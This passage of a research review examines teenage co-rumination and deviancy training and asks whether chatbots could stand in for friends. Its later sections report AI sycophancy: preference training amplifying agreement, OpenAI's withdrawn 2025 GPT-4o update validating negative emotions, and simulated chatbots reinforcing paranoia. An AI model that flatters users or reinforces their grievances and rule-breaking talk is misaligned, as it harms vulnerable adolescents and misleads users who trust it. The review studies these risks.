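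Research on clinical depression points the other way. Stone, Uhrlass and Gibb found in 2010 that young people who co-ruminated more were more likely to have had a depressive disorder in the past, but this could easily mean that depression leads to co-rumination. A 2011 study by Stone, Hankin, Gibb and Abela is more informative because co-rumination predicted future depressive episodes, including first ones. Bastin and colleagues add that it predicted the episodes' severity and length. An earlier episode can't explain a first one, but milder unhappiness still could, if it led a teenager first to talk endlessly with a friend and later to become depressed.

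Families might also explain the link between co-rumination and anxiety, since some children inherit a tendency to worry or grow up in homes where everyone worries. Luo and Luo describe a study that controlled for this by comparing identical twins, who share their genes and their home. Differences in co-rumination between the twins still predicted differences in anxiety. But if one twin had a worse year at school, that twin might have both more to discuss and more to be anxious about.

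Once a study accounts for how unhappy teenagers were to begin with, the average harm from co-rumination is probably real but modest, and much smaller than the correlation of 0.30 suggests. But according to Malamut and Andrews, recent research has found that some adolescents only benefit from co-rumination, others only suffer from it, and others both benefit and suffer.

### Brooding together and reflecting together

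Some of the inconsistency may come from the questionnaire, which adds together kinds of talk that have different effects. Researchers on solitary rumination distinguish brooding, or dwelling passively on what is wrong, from reflection, or trying to understand it. Brooding is linked to depression much more consistently than reflection is. In 2014 Margot Bastin and colleagues in Belgium applied the distinction to pairs of friends. Co-brooding means lingering on bad feelings and imagining catastrophes together, and co-reflection means trying together to understand a problem and its causes.

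When the friends discuss the girl's quarrel with her classmate, they are co-brooding if they list everything that could go wrong at Saturday's party and co-reflecting if they try to work out why the classmate was angry. The original questionnaire counts both towards the same score.

In the 2014 study, co-brooding predicted a rise in depressive symptoms over three months, while co-reflection predicted a fall. Both results were adjusted for the teenagers' earlier symptoms and their solitary rumination. If the findings hold up, they would mean that friends can talk about a problem at length without harm, and perhaps with some benefit, as long as they are trying to understand it.

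The attempt to repeat it only partly succeeded. Bastin and colleagues followed 313 pupils aged 9 to 17 for two months, and neither co-reflection nor co-brooding predicted a change in depressive symptoms across the whole group. Among girls, co-reflection predicted a fall in symptoms (a standardized effect of −0.17) and co-brooding predicted a rise (0.16), though the co-brooding result narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis. Neither significantly predicted a change among boys.

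Even the results for girls depended on a transformation of the depression scores. Most pupils have few symptoms and a few have many, so the researchers took logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme scores. With the original scores, neither kind of talk predicted later depression in girls. Symptoms also changed little in two months. Earlier depression and friendship quality accounted for 60% of the variation in later depression, and adding the two kinds of talk did not raise that figure. The researchers had excluded 127 pupils whose best friend changed between the surveys, and the remaining pupils were somewhat less depressed than those left out. The distinction between the two kinds of talk is plausible and fits what researchers know about solitary rumination, but two studies with uneven results don't establish it.

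Malamut and Andrews distinguished between having classmates to confide in and co-ruminating with them, which means talking about problems at length and repeatedly. They asked 579 Finnish pupils in grades 4 to 9 which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with, and how they talked with each one. Pupils who named more classmates had slightly fewer internalizing symptoms (an effect of −0.12). Popularity did not explain this result, which remained when the researchers allowed for the number of friends. Pupils who co-ruminated more with the classmates they named had more symptoms (0.22) and also closer friendships (0.20).

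These results compare pupils at a single point in time, and depressed pupils may have fewer confidants because they have withdrawn from their friends. Pupils could also name only classmates, which left out confidants such as a cousin or a best friend at another school. When the researchers repeated the survey two to four weeks later, the link between more confidants and fewer symptoms was significant only after they adjusted for age and gender. The link between co-rumination and symptoms held up better, but unhappy teenagers may describe the same conversation as longer and gloomier than others would. Pupils also sometimes disagreed about whether they confided in each other. In 37% of cases where both had taken part, the classmate a pupil named did not name the pupil in return.

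Researchers can avoid some of that difficulty by recording two friends as each discusses a personal problem. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* (van der Mey-Baijens, Buil and colleagues, 2022) cites work of this kind by Rose and colleagues that linked internalizing problems particularly to dwelling on the problem and on the bad feelings about it. Rose's questionnaire also covers speculating and urging each other to talk, but neither stood out in the same way.

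### What happens during and after the conversation

In studies of mood during these conversations, bad feelings rise most when neither friend turns to distraction or problem-solving. Research cited in the protocol *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* indicates that these feelings persist after the conversation ends.

Experiments on solitary rumination support the comparison with distraction. Depressed and anxious moods last longer in distressed people prompted to ruminate than in those prompted to distract themselves. But these experiments measure mood over a short period, so they don't show whether rumination leads to depression six months later. Distraction also leaves the quarrel unresolved. A girl who watches a film with her friend may feel better that evening and still have to face the classmate on Monday, so solving the problem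 has an advantage that a mood scale taken straight afterwards can miss.

A habit of thinking could connect the short-term effect with the long-term one. Yang, Tian and Zhang (2026), reviewing earlier studies in *Best friends’ and adolescents’ depressive symptoms in early adolescence*, report that co-rumination predicts increases in a teenager's own rumination, which in turn raises depressive symptoms. Bastin and colleagues suggest that girls in particular may learn from these conversations how to think about their problems when they are alone. For example, a girl whose friend asks what a classmate meant by "whatever" may lie awake asking herself the same question after the friend goes home. If this is right, counting the hours spent talking underestimates the exposure. A learned habit would also explain why co-reflection might help, since a girl could just as well learn to ask herself what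 caused a quarrel and whether she can mend it.

According to Stone (2010), friends normally protect each other against distress, but a friendship centered on co-rumination may add to it. The *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* protocol cites a study in which co-rumination suppressed the benefit that young people otherwise got from seeking a friend's support.

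That ordinary benefit is small. Van der Mey-Baijens and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which support from close friends was weakly associated with fewer depressive symptoms, and several recent studies that found no link. Some of the supportive friends in those studies were presumably co-ruminating, which could have lowered the average benefit. It is also possible that having a good friend offers little protection against depression.

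### On the phone, by text and online

Rose's questionnaire does not distinguish between talking in person and texting. Battaglini (2024), in *Communication modality matters*, measured co-rumination separately by text, by phone and in person. Depressive symptoms rose among adolescents who co-ruminated more by phone, but also among those who co-ruminated less by text. Co-rumination in person was associated with better friendships at the time but predicted worse ones later.

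The result on texting has several possible explanations. Writing a message takes some thought, and the wait for a reply gives a teenager time to cool down or do something else. Alternatively, teenagers who exchange few messages about their problems may have nobody to send them to, so texting may only be a sign of having friends. Nobody in the study was assigned to text or to call, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Its finding on friendships also conflicts with those of Rose and of Felton and colleagues, which is a reason to repeat the study before relying much on either result.

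The Swedish study is the best-known evidence that co-rumination can protect someone. Van Zalk and Tillfors recruited 526 teenagers aged about 13 to 15, starting with 423 pupils at one school and then adding 103 of their online friends. An online friend was someone who mattered to the teenager and whom the teenager knew only online. Social anxiety, such as fear of speaking in class or going to a party, generally led to more depressive symptoms. But among the most socially anxious, those who co-ruminated more with their best online friend had fewer depressive symptoms eight months later.

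Van Zalk and Tillfors explain this by suggesting that a teenager who is afraid of classmates may have nobody to confide in at school, so talking too much about problems with an online friend may be better than not talking to anyone. The conversations might also give a shy teenager some practice dealing with people. Teenagers with little social anxiety got no such benefit. The least depressed teenagers were those who were not socially anxious and did not co-ruminate much.

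The protective effect was significant over the first eight months but not for symptoms at the third survey. Only 175 of the 526 teenagers named the same best online friend at more than one survey, so many of these friendships were short-lived. The surveys ran from 2010 to 2012, when online friends mostly typed to each other at computers.

### Does depression spread between friends?

Co-rumination involves two people going over a problem, so it may harm the listener as well. Schwartz-Mette and Rose, in *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships*, followed 274 pairs of friends in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9 for six months. Children and teenagers whose friend had more depressive symptoms at the start developed more themselves. Anxiety spread too, but only among girls and older boys. Co-rumination helped to explain the spread of depression, but ordinary confiding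 did not. This is the most direct evidence that a particular way of talking can spread depressive symptoms between friends.

The *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* protocol lists several ways talking over problems with a friend could make a teenager worse. A girl who hears about her friend's misery every evening may start to feel it too. A depressed friend may also interpret whatever the girl brings up in the bleakest way, or keep turning the conversation back to herself. Spending hours on problems also leaves less time for anything enjoyable, whoever is listening.

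The evidence that depression spreads between friends is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues cite one review that found peers had a small influence on depressive symptoms, and another in which only four of seven studies found that adolescents grew more like their peers in depression over time. A recent study found that close friends' symptoms had no effect. In Yang and colleagues' own survey of 939 Chinese pupils with an average age of 13, girls whose best friends were more depressed had poorer friendships and ruminated more, and both were associated with depressive symptoms. The poorer friendships are hard to reconcile with the idea that shared misery brings girls together, although a friend's depression may harm the friendship without any co-rumination. Yang and colleagues did not measure co-rumination, and they surveyed the pupils only once.

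A much bigger study reduces the problem of selection by looking at ninth-grade classmates, whom pupils do not generally choose, instead of friends. *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks* (Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues, 2024) used Finnish national registers covering 713,809 people born from 1985 to 1997. It excluded anyone who already had a diagnosis and followed the rest from about age 16 for a median of 11 years.

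Pupils with more than one classmate who had a mental disorder were diagnosed with one at a 5% higher rate than pupils with none. With one such classmate, the difference was 1% and not statistically significant. About a quarter of the pupils eventually received a diagnosis, so a 5% increase would mean about 26 diagnosed pupils in every 100 instead of 25. The increase was larger in the first year, at 18% with more than one diagnosed classmate and 9% with one. It was also larger for some conditions. Over the whole period, pupils with more than one classmate who had a mood disorder, such as depression, were 10% more likely to be diagnosed with one.

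Effects this small could come from something the researchers did not measure. Adjusting for differences between schools, areas and families reduced the first-year increase for mood disorders from 32% to 21%, and better information on those differences might reduce it further. Going to a school with an unusually high rate of diagnosis made more difference than having diagnosed classmates. The registers also don't record who was friends with whom or what they talked about, so the study is not evidence for co-rumination in particular.

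The effect peaks within a year, which seems fast for contagion, since depression usually takes a while to develop and longer to diagnose. Alho and colleagues point out that a pupil who knows someone with a diagnosis may be readier to seek help. In that case, some of the extra diagnoses would belong to teenagers who were already ill, and knowing a diagnosed classmate would have helped them. The study is useful mainly because it makes a large effect of ordinary classmates unlikely. A best friend could have a much stronger effect, but researchers would have to look for it in smaller studies, where friends have chosen each other.

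### Who is at risk?

Girls co-ruminate more than boys in most studies, but it is less clear that co-rumination harms them more. The harm appeared only in girls in the 2007 study by Rose, Carlson and Waller and in the Belgian study of co-brooding. Among the Italian adults, co-rumination correlated with depression in women (0.14) but not in men (0.03). However, Bastin and colleagues list four studies of adolescents that found no such gender difference, and Malamut and Andrews found no difference by gender or age in Finland.

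For some boys, co-rumination may even help. Rose and colleagues (2017) found that boys with more depressive symptoms had more trouble with their peers, but only if they did not co-ruminate. Boys who co-ruminate are at least talking about their problems, which many boys don't do.

Part of the explanation may be what friends talk about. Girls discuss interpersonal problems more often than boys do, and Balsamo and colleagues cite a study in which co-rumination was associated with depression when it concerned these problems but not when it concerned other kinds of stress. Starr and Davila's result about romance fits with this. After a failed maths test, the mark and the resit date are known, but two friends can spend weeks discussing what a classmate really thinks of one of them without finding out, because only the classmate knows.

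Temperament also seems to matter. Luo and Luo surveyed 765 Chinese adolescents and found that those high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel bad easily, co-ruminated more and were more exposed to its risks. Neuroticism also accounted for the difference in co-rumination between girls and boys. Conscientious teenagers who co-ruminated were less prone to depression, and agreeable ones were less prone to anxiety. But the survey took place only once, so anxious teenagers may simply have scored high on neuroticism, co-rumination and anxiety at the same time. In *Co-Rumination Moderates the Relation between Emotional Competencies and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, Miller, Borowski and Zeman (2020) had better data because they observed 101 pairs of friends and followed them for two years. They found that the outcome for girls depended on how aware they were of their own emotions.

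Both secure and anxious teenagers co-ruminate. Bastin and colleagues followed 1,549 Flemish pupils for three years and found more co-rumination among those with a cheerful, sociable temperament, those who trusted their mothers to be there for them, and those who feared that people close to them would abandon them. A high score can therefore come from a confident girl who talks about everything or a frightened one who can't let a problem go. If co-rumination mainly harms frightened teenagers, studies that combine the two groups will find a weak average effect even if the harm to the frightened ones is substantial.

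### Trying to reduce it

The most convincing test of whether co-rumination causes harm would be to reduce it in some pairs of friends and not in others. The Dutch trial aims to do this. The paper on it, published in January 2024, is a protocol, so it has no results yet. The researchers planned to recruit 160 pairs of girls aged 13 to 15 who co-ruminate a lot. Half would get a 14-week programme called Happy Friends, Positive Minds, and the rest would get whatever help their schools normally offer. Some pairs would start in the 2023–24 school year and others in 2024–25, with a last follow-up a year after the programme.

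Each pair takes the programme together, through weekly online lessons and an app. The girls learn to notice how they talk to each other and to balance talk about problems with pleasant activities and good news. They also practise keeping a friend's distress separate from their own. The researchers want to preserve the closeness, so they do not ask the pairs to stop confiding or to see less of each other. They will measure depression, anxiety and friendship quality, and will both observe the girls' conversations and ask about them.

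Even if the girls in the programme feel better, the reason might not be a change in how they talk to each other. They also learn mindfulness, which has reduced depression and anxiety in other trials with adolescents. The repeated measurements during the programme should help, because they can show whether the girls began to co-ruminate less before their mood improved. A group that learned mindfulness without the material on friendship would be a better comparison, but the trial has only two groups.

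## Could a chatbot play the friend's part?

A friend who laughs at a shoplifting story may also have stolen things himself, his opinion may matter at school, and he can come along next time. A friend who listens to a quarrel for the fifth time also does several things at once, and a chatbot could do some of them without the others. The comparison below is inferred from the peer research and from what chatbots can do. Nobody has tested each component separately.

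| Process | Component | What the friend does | Could a chatbot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviancy training | Contingent approval | Laughs more at rule-breaking than at other talk | Only if its replies favour rule-breaking |
| Deviancy training | Modelling | Breaks rules, or tells stories of having done so | In words only, by playing a character or reporting what others do |
| Deviancy training | Social status | Has a standing at school that makes his approval worth having | No, though users may treat it as an authority |
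| Deviancy training | Shared activity | Goes along to the shop | No |
| Deviancy training | Opportunity | Provides a lookout, a dare or an evening away from adults | Possibly information, but no company |
| Co-rumination | Prompting | Asks for more detail and more guesses | Yes |
| Co-rumination | Rehearsal | Goes over the same problem again | Yes, at any hour |
| Co-rumination | Mutual disclosure | Brings problems of her own | Only in imitation |
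| Co-rumination | Growing closeness | Becomes a closer friend | On the user's side only |

Co-rumination seems easier for a chatbot to reproduce than deviancy training, because co-rumination is almost entirely talk. Much of deviancy training depends on who the friend is and where he can go. But the most important element in the theory is that the friend approves of rule-breaking more than of other behaviour, and a chatbot that approves of everything may not do that at all.

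### Does approving of everything reward anything?

Simon and Baum's objection to the studies of filmed boys also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot approves of nine in ten remarks, whatever the topic, then any mix of topics satisfies the matching law, so the law predicts no shift towards rule-breaking.

The later version of the law, with its adjustable numbers for sensitivity (s) and bias (b), leads to much the same conclusion. Let p₁ be the chance that a remark about rule-breaking wins approval, and p₂ the chance for any other remark. The rewards are then p₁B₁ and p₂B₂. Putting these into the equation with s at its typical laboratory value of 0.8, and solving for the balance of talk, gives

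B₁ / B₂ = b⁵ × (p₁ / p₂)⁴

If the two chances are equal, the last term is 1 and only the boy's own bias matters. With b at 0.5, about 3% of his talk would be about rule-breaking, whether the chatbot approved of 90% or 10% of his remarks.

A small imbalance makes more difference. If the chatbot approves of 90% of remarks about rule-breaking and 80% of the rest, the last term becomes 1.6, and rule-breaking rises to nearly 5% of the talk. This effect depends heavily on sensitivity. At s = 0.5, the same imbalance would multiply the ratio by only 1.13. McDowell and Caron found that the talk of more deviant boys followed their friends' reactions less closely, and the adults in Simon and Baum's experiment hardly responded to approval. Nobody has fitted the equation to a teenager and a chatbot, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that researchers should look at how a chatbot's approval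 differs between topics, as well as how often it approves.

The law also covers only shares of talk, not amounts. A boy who enjoys the approval may talk to the chatbot more about everything, including shoplifting. But agreement alone may not attract him much. Simon and Baum describe a 1961 experiment in which Azrin and colleagues had four trained experimenters hold casual conversations while saying nothing except that they agreed with the other person's opinions. All 12 people they talked to left the room within ten minutes. Chatbots also joke, ask questions and explain things, which may do more than agreement to keep a teenager talking.

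### How harm could still arise

Despite this reassuring result, a chatbot could still play the friend's part in at least two ways. Both are inferences from the peer research, and no study has tested either with teenagers and a chatbot.

A teenager could start telling a chatbot some of what he now tells other people. Suppose the people a boy usually talks to approve of 10% of his remarks about shoplifting, because most of them object, and 50% of his other remarks. Talk of shoplifting is then a fifth as likely to win approval as other talk. If he takes half of each kind of talk to a chatbot that approves of 90% of remarks on any topic, the overall chances of approval become 50% and 70%, so talk of shoplifting is about 70% as likely to win approval as other talk. The move removes most of the relative penalty on talking about shoplifting, even though the chatbot approves of both kinds of talk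 equally often. He also has most to gain by moving the shoplifting stories first, since their chance of approval rises from 10% to 90%, while that of his other remarks rises from 50% to 90%.

The effect could outlast the conversations with the chatbot. McDowell and Caron suggest that boys differ in how strongly they favour ordinary talk because they have been rewarded and punished differently for breaking rules. If so, a boy who hears few objections from a chatbot for a year might come to favour ordinary talk less, and he might then talk differently with his friends too.

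By the same arithmetic, a chatbot would benefit a boy who usually talks to a friend who laughs mainly when he mentions theft. If the chatbot replied as warmly to talk about his maths test as to talk about theft, it would weaken the friend's influence. Whether turning to a chatbot does harm therefore depends on whom it replaces.

The chatbot's approval could also become uneven as a conversation goes on. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain that chatbots adapt their style to what the conversation has revealed about the user. In a 2025 version of the paper, they add that even typing "thanks!" instead of "thanks" can reveal a preference that affects later replies. If a boy tells the shoplifting story with jokes and capital letters but mentions the maths test in four plain words, the story will probably get the livelier reply. That reply encourages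 him to tell another, and the more stories the conversation contains, the more they shape what the chatbot generates next.

A chatbot that follows its user's lead should strengthen whatever interest the user brings, whether that is football or breaking rules. In the second case, the conversations would look much like the lengthening bouts of deviant talk that Granic and Dishion timed between friends. The danger would therefore be greatest for teenagers who already enjoy talking about breaking rules.

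### Whose approval counts?

All this assumes that a teenager values a chatbot's approval. The closest experimental evidence comes from studies in which teenagers exchanged text with fictitious peers.

For *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*, Cohen and Prinstein (2006) told 43 boys aged 16 and 17 that they were in a chat room with three other pupils from their year, but a computer program generated all three. The screen listed each invented pupil's hobbies and best friends, who were real pupils at the school. About half the boys saw popular pupils listed as the best friends, and the others saw unpopular ones. The invented pupils gave the same answers in both cases.

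The boys read about situations such as an offer of marijuana at a concert and chose what they would do from a list. The invented pupils answered first, and usually chose something riskier or more aggressive than boys at the school normally did. Boys who thought these pupils were popular gave riskier answers than boys who thought they were unpopular, by 0.73 standard deviations. The difference was almost as large, at 0.69, when the boys answered again after apparently logging off, believing that nobody could see. Finally, two of the invented pupils voted to remove the third from the chat room, and the real boy had the deciding vote. Of the boys who thought the pupils were popular, 86% voted him out, compared with 52% of those who thought they were unpopular.

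The popular pupils made the boys' answers riskier. When the unpopular pupils endorsed risky behaviour, the boys gave safer answers than they did on comparison questions where those pupils gave ordinary answers. A boy's level of aggression before the experiment made no detectable difference to either effect.

The experiment shows that a few lines of program-generated text, without laughter or praise, can change what teenage boys say they would do, and even how they treat someone they believe to be a schoolmate. But the boys thought they were dealing with real pupils, whom they might later meet. The same text had opposite effects depending on who seemed to have sent it, which suggests that the effect came from the supposed sender's status at school. A chatbot has no such status, so a teenager who knows it is a program might treat its approval like that of a popular pupil, like that of an unpopular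 one, or as worthless.

Socially anxious boys were less selective, going along with unpopular pupils about as readily as with popular ones when others could see their answers. They might also be more open to a chatbot's approval, but that is a guess from a very small sample, and the pattern did not appear when the boys answered privately.

Having company, real or invented, doesn't automatically make teenagers reckless. In *Explore with Me*, teenagers exchanged a few personal details by chat with a supposed peer of their own age and sex, then played a risk-taking game believing that this peer was watching them by webcam. They took fewer risks than when they played unobserved. This peer hadn't endorsed anything, whereas Cohen and Prinstein's invented peers had all recommended misbehavior.

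Other research on conformity gives reasons to expect a chatbot to have less influence than a friend. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from outside it. According to *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*, teenagers may follow others in private because they want to belong, or because other people's choices inform them when they are unsure what to do. Friends' choices may be especially informative because friends are similar to them. A chatbot can't offer membership of a group, but it can readily guide a teenager who is unsure what to do.

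A chatbot's influence may come from how intelligent it seems. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A boy might not care whether a chatbot seems impressed by the stolen can, but still believe it when it tells him that shops write off small thefts.

A chatbot might also influence adolescents as a friend's example does, even though it has never stolen anything itself. The pupils in Hoyer and colleagues' traffic-light task responded to just a figure for how many peers had broken the rule. Among younger pupils, rule-breaking was about 18% when peers mostly followed the rule and 67% when they mostly broke it. Among older pupils, it rose from 30% to 79%. A chatbot that told a boy most people his age had shoplifted might have some of this effect if he believed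 it. An accurate figure could help a boy who overestimates how many have, and Cohen and Prinstein recommend correcting such beliefs to prevent risky behaviour.

Some teenagers also talk to chatbots that play characters, and a character can boast of crimes in as much detail as any friend. Teenagers probably vary a lot in whether they take such a character as an example or as fiction, as they do with characters in films.

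### Going over a problem with a chatbot

Co-rumination requires a partner who will keep discussing a problem, but that partner doesn't have to be popular. A chatbot can ask a girl in any number of ways what a classmate meant by "whatever", and it can offer guesses about Saturday's party for as long as she wants them. If it stores earlier conversations, she can return to the subject without explaining again who everyone is.

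Mutual disclosure is harder for a chatbot to reproduce. It can generate a sentence about having once felt left out, but it has no such experience to share. The conversation therefore stays on the adolescent's problem, whereas with a friend, half the hour might go to the friend's own troubles. An hour with a chatbot could therefore involve more time dwelling on one problem than an hour with a friend.

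Only the girl can come to feel closer, but that may be enough. The peer studies suggest a loop in which her own feeling of closeness brings her back, so the loop could work with a chatbot that feels nothing.

She may not get the same benefits from a chatbot as from a friend. In Rose's 2002 study, confiding was associated with better friendships, and dwelling on unhappiness by oneself was associated with distress. A long conversation with a chatbot may be closer to dwelling on a problem by oneself, with prompts. If so, the girl could end up with the distress but without the closer friendship. This is speculation, but it implies that a chatbot could be worse than a co-ruminating friend even if both said the same things.

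Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop that can strengthen a user's beliefs. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it, partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot then bases its next reply partly on that firmer statement. In extreme cases, they argue, the result resembles *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Their main concern is psychiatric illness, and two of them report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics.

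They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, a worry similar to the girl's about her classmate. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Higher ratings for the user's messages predicted higher ratings for the chatbot's next replies (a coefficient of 0.45), and higher ratings for the chatbot's replies predicted higher ratings for the user's next messages (0.37).

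The first result is more useful because it concerns a chatbot's behavior and is evidence that this model's replies follow a worried user's tone. The second concerns a program imitating a person, and Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about how people think. The coefficients alone also don't describe a runaway process. If they represent points on the rating scale, one extra point of paranoia from the user adds 0.45 to the reply and, through that reply, about 0.17 to the user's next message. An effect that shrinks this fast would die out unless something else kept it going, such as each side's tendency to continue in the tone already set. Dohnány and colleagues also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

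A human friend might interrupt the loop by suggesting the lunch was probably an oversight. According to Dohnány and colleagues, chatbots give up a position too easily when users challenge it and may fail to push back when users cross social boundaries. A user who dislikes a reply can also start a new conversation or tell the chatbot to behave differently. The girl can't reset her friend in this way. Her friend may remember on Thursday what she said about the classmate on Monday and point out that the story has changed.

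Dohnány and colleagues expect socially anxious people to be at particular risk, because a chatbot won't reject them and they may come to prefer it to human company. Van Zalk and Tillfors found that co-rumination with an online friend was protective for socially anxious teenagers, and chatbots might offer them the same relief. But an online friend can lose interest or take offence, and learning to cope with that may be part of what helped.

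### Losing practice with people

A chatbot could also harm a teenager's relationships without reinforcing anything, by taking up time the teenager would otherwise spend with other people. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues make this argument in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*.

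The researchers use the term "relational displacement" for talking to AI instead of people. Teenagers who advised them gave examples such as asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or for homework help instead of contacting a classmate. The researchers worry that teenagers who avoid difficult conversations lose chances to learn skills that help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness. Displacement would also leave fewer people in a position to object, so the boy could talk about shoplifting without a penalty.

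Ha and colleagues' other concern is "maladaptive relational learning", in which teenagers form unrealistic expectations of other people. A girl whose chatbot always answers at once and takes her side may expect the same from a boyfriend and feel rejected when he takes an hour to reply and then disagrees. The researchers think this could increase vulnerability to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Pediatrics*, makes the related point that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice.

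Teenagers' accounts support these arguments, but neither article measures a loss of social skills. The displacement argument is strongest when the teenager would otherwise have had the difficult conversation. A girl who asks a chatbot how to apologise and then apologises has lost nothing, and one who would otherwise have spent the evening co-ruminating may be better off. Ha and colleagues also recognise benefits for teenagers who have little other support, including some who are disabled, live in rural areas or are LGBTQIA+.

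Better evidence may come from a study that Ha is leading. ASU News reports that the researchers are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will follow them for 18 months using data from the teenagers' own devices. The study could show whether conversations with partners become rarer or more hostile as teenagers use chatbots more. Because the researchers will not control who uses chatbots, they may still find it hard to tell whether chatbot use damaged a relationship or a failing relationship led someone to use a chatbot.

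### What a chatbot lacks

A chatbot should be safer than a friend in several respects, most clearly because it commits no offences alongside the user. *Behavior Patterns of Antisocial Teenagers Interacting with Parents and Peers* found no significant difference in how much teenagers at risk of antisocial behaviour and other teenagers spoke with their friends, and suggests that the two groups may differ more in what they do with those friends. This finding is weak evidence about activities, but it fits with the Kentucky study, in which pupils' offending rose and fell with the time they spent hanging around away from adults. A boy who spends Friday night in his bedroom talking to a chatbot may therefore have a less dangerous evening than if he had been out with friends and no adults, even if the chatbot encourages his stories.

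*Testing a first online intervention to reduce conformity to cyber aggression* notes that research has linked teenagers' conformity to aggression with peers who accept it and with reduced accountability. A chatbot is not a peer, but a boy who plans something with it in private may feel that he has nobody to answer to. He can also ask it for practical information that a friend his age would not have.

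A chatbot also has no distress of its own to pass on, whereas a depressed friend may spread hers through co-rumination. The girl's real friend may benefit too, if she no longer has to hear about the quarrel every night. But a chatbot's replies can still be gloomy, and Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's moods. A chatbot that copied the girl's tone might therefore lower her mood further, while one that stayed calm might raise it.

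The effect of a chatbot's inability to tire is harder to judge. A friend gets bored or has to go to bed, which limits co-rumination, whereas a chatbot is still available at two in the morning. But a tired friend may also become impatient or start avoiding the girl, and losing a friend would be hard on an unhappy teenager. Endless patience would do the most good in a chatbot that, after her fifth account of the quarrel, could also help her think about something other than what the classmate meant.

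Developers can try to build such a chatbot, but nobody can redesign a best friend. Dohnány and colleagues regard the balance between replies that encourage attachment and replies that maintain boundaries, such as by directing users to other people, as partly a design choice. A single change could reach millions of teenagers, for better or worse. Commercial pressure to keep users engaged may make the design worse. Teenagers also have choices. If the boy's usual assistant stops showing interest in his shoplifting, he can tell it to play a character who is interested, or find another chatbot that will.

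## Do chatbots affirm rule-breaking and dwelling on problems, and why?

Chatbots take their users' side more often than people do, largely because they rarely object. But they approve of harmful actions less readily than ordinary ones, so tests of the main chatbots do not show the preference for rule-breaking that deviancy training requires. A few products come closer to that preference. Researchers know much less about whether chatbots encourage users to dwell on problems, because tests with distressed users have mostly focused on dangerous replies.

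### Why chatbots tend to agree

A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it to give replies that people like. In one common method, raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with that program.

Suppose a girl writes about a quarrel with a classmate. One reply tells her the classmate was cruel. The other says that the message sounds hurtful and asks how the classmate might describe what happened. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, training can do more than reproduce that preference. In the standard mathematical description of the method,

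odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer a reply, and β is how firmly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to give the two replies equally often, six raters in ten prefer the one that takes the girl's side, and β is 0.2, the odds of that reply become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The chatbot now takes her side 88% of the time. Real training is more complicated, and developers can tell raters to mark down flattery, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

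People seem to prefer agreement. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants considered a conflict of their own, or one they imagined themselves in, and rated replies that endorsed their side 9 to 15% higher than replies that disapproved. A paid rater reading about a stranger's conflict may care less about who gets the blame, so training on users' own ratings is probably riskier than training on paid raters' ratings.

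OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), says the withdrawal followed concerns that the more agreeable model was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs. OpenAI said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But the episode shows that a chatbot can become noticeably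 more sycophantic while still scoring well on the usual measures of quality.

Commercial incentives may have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it brings users back, and participants in their experiments were more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again. But the experiments measured users' intentions, not developers' decisions. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests that flattery can also hurt a company once it becomes obvious.

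Besides training, a chatbot's behavior depends on written instructions from developers and users about the character it should play. In an earlier version of the same article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe making two chatbots from GPT-4o by changing a few lines of such instructions. One treated the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. A teenager who sets up a companion chatbot to be loyal and never judge is doing something similar, perhaps without thinking of it as a request for agreement.

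The conversation adds to this, because each reply builds on what the user has already said. If the chatbot stores memories, a girl's account of a quarrel with a classmate can shape the next day's conversation too. She may be right about the classmate, but no one who would dispute her account takes part in the conversation.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

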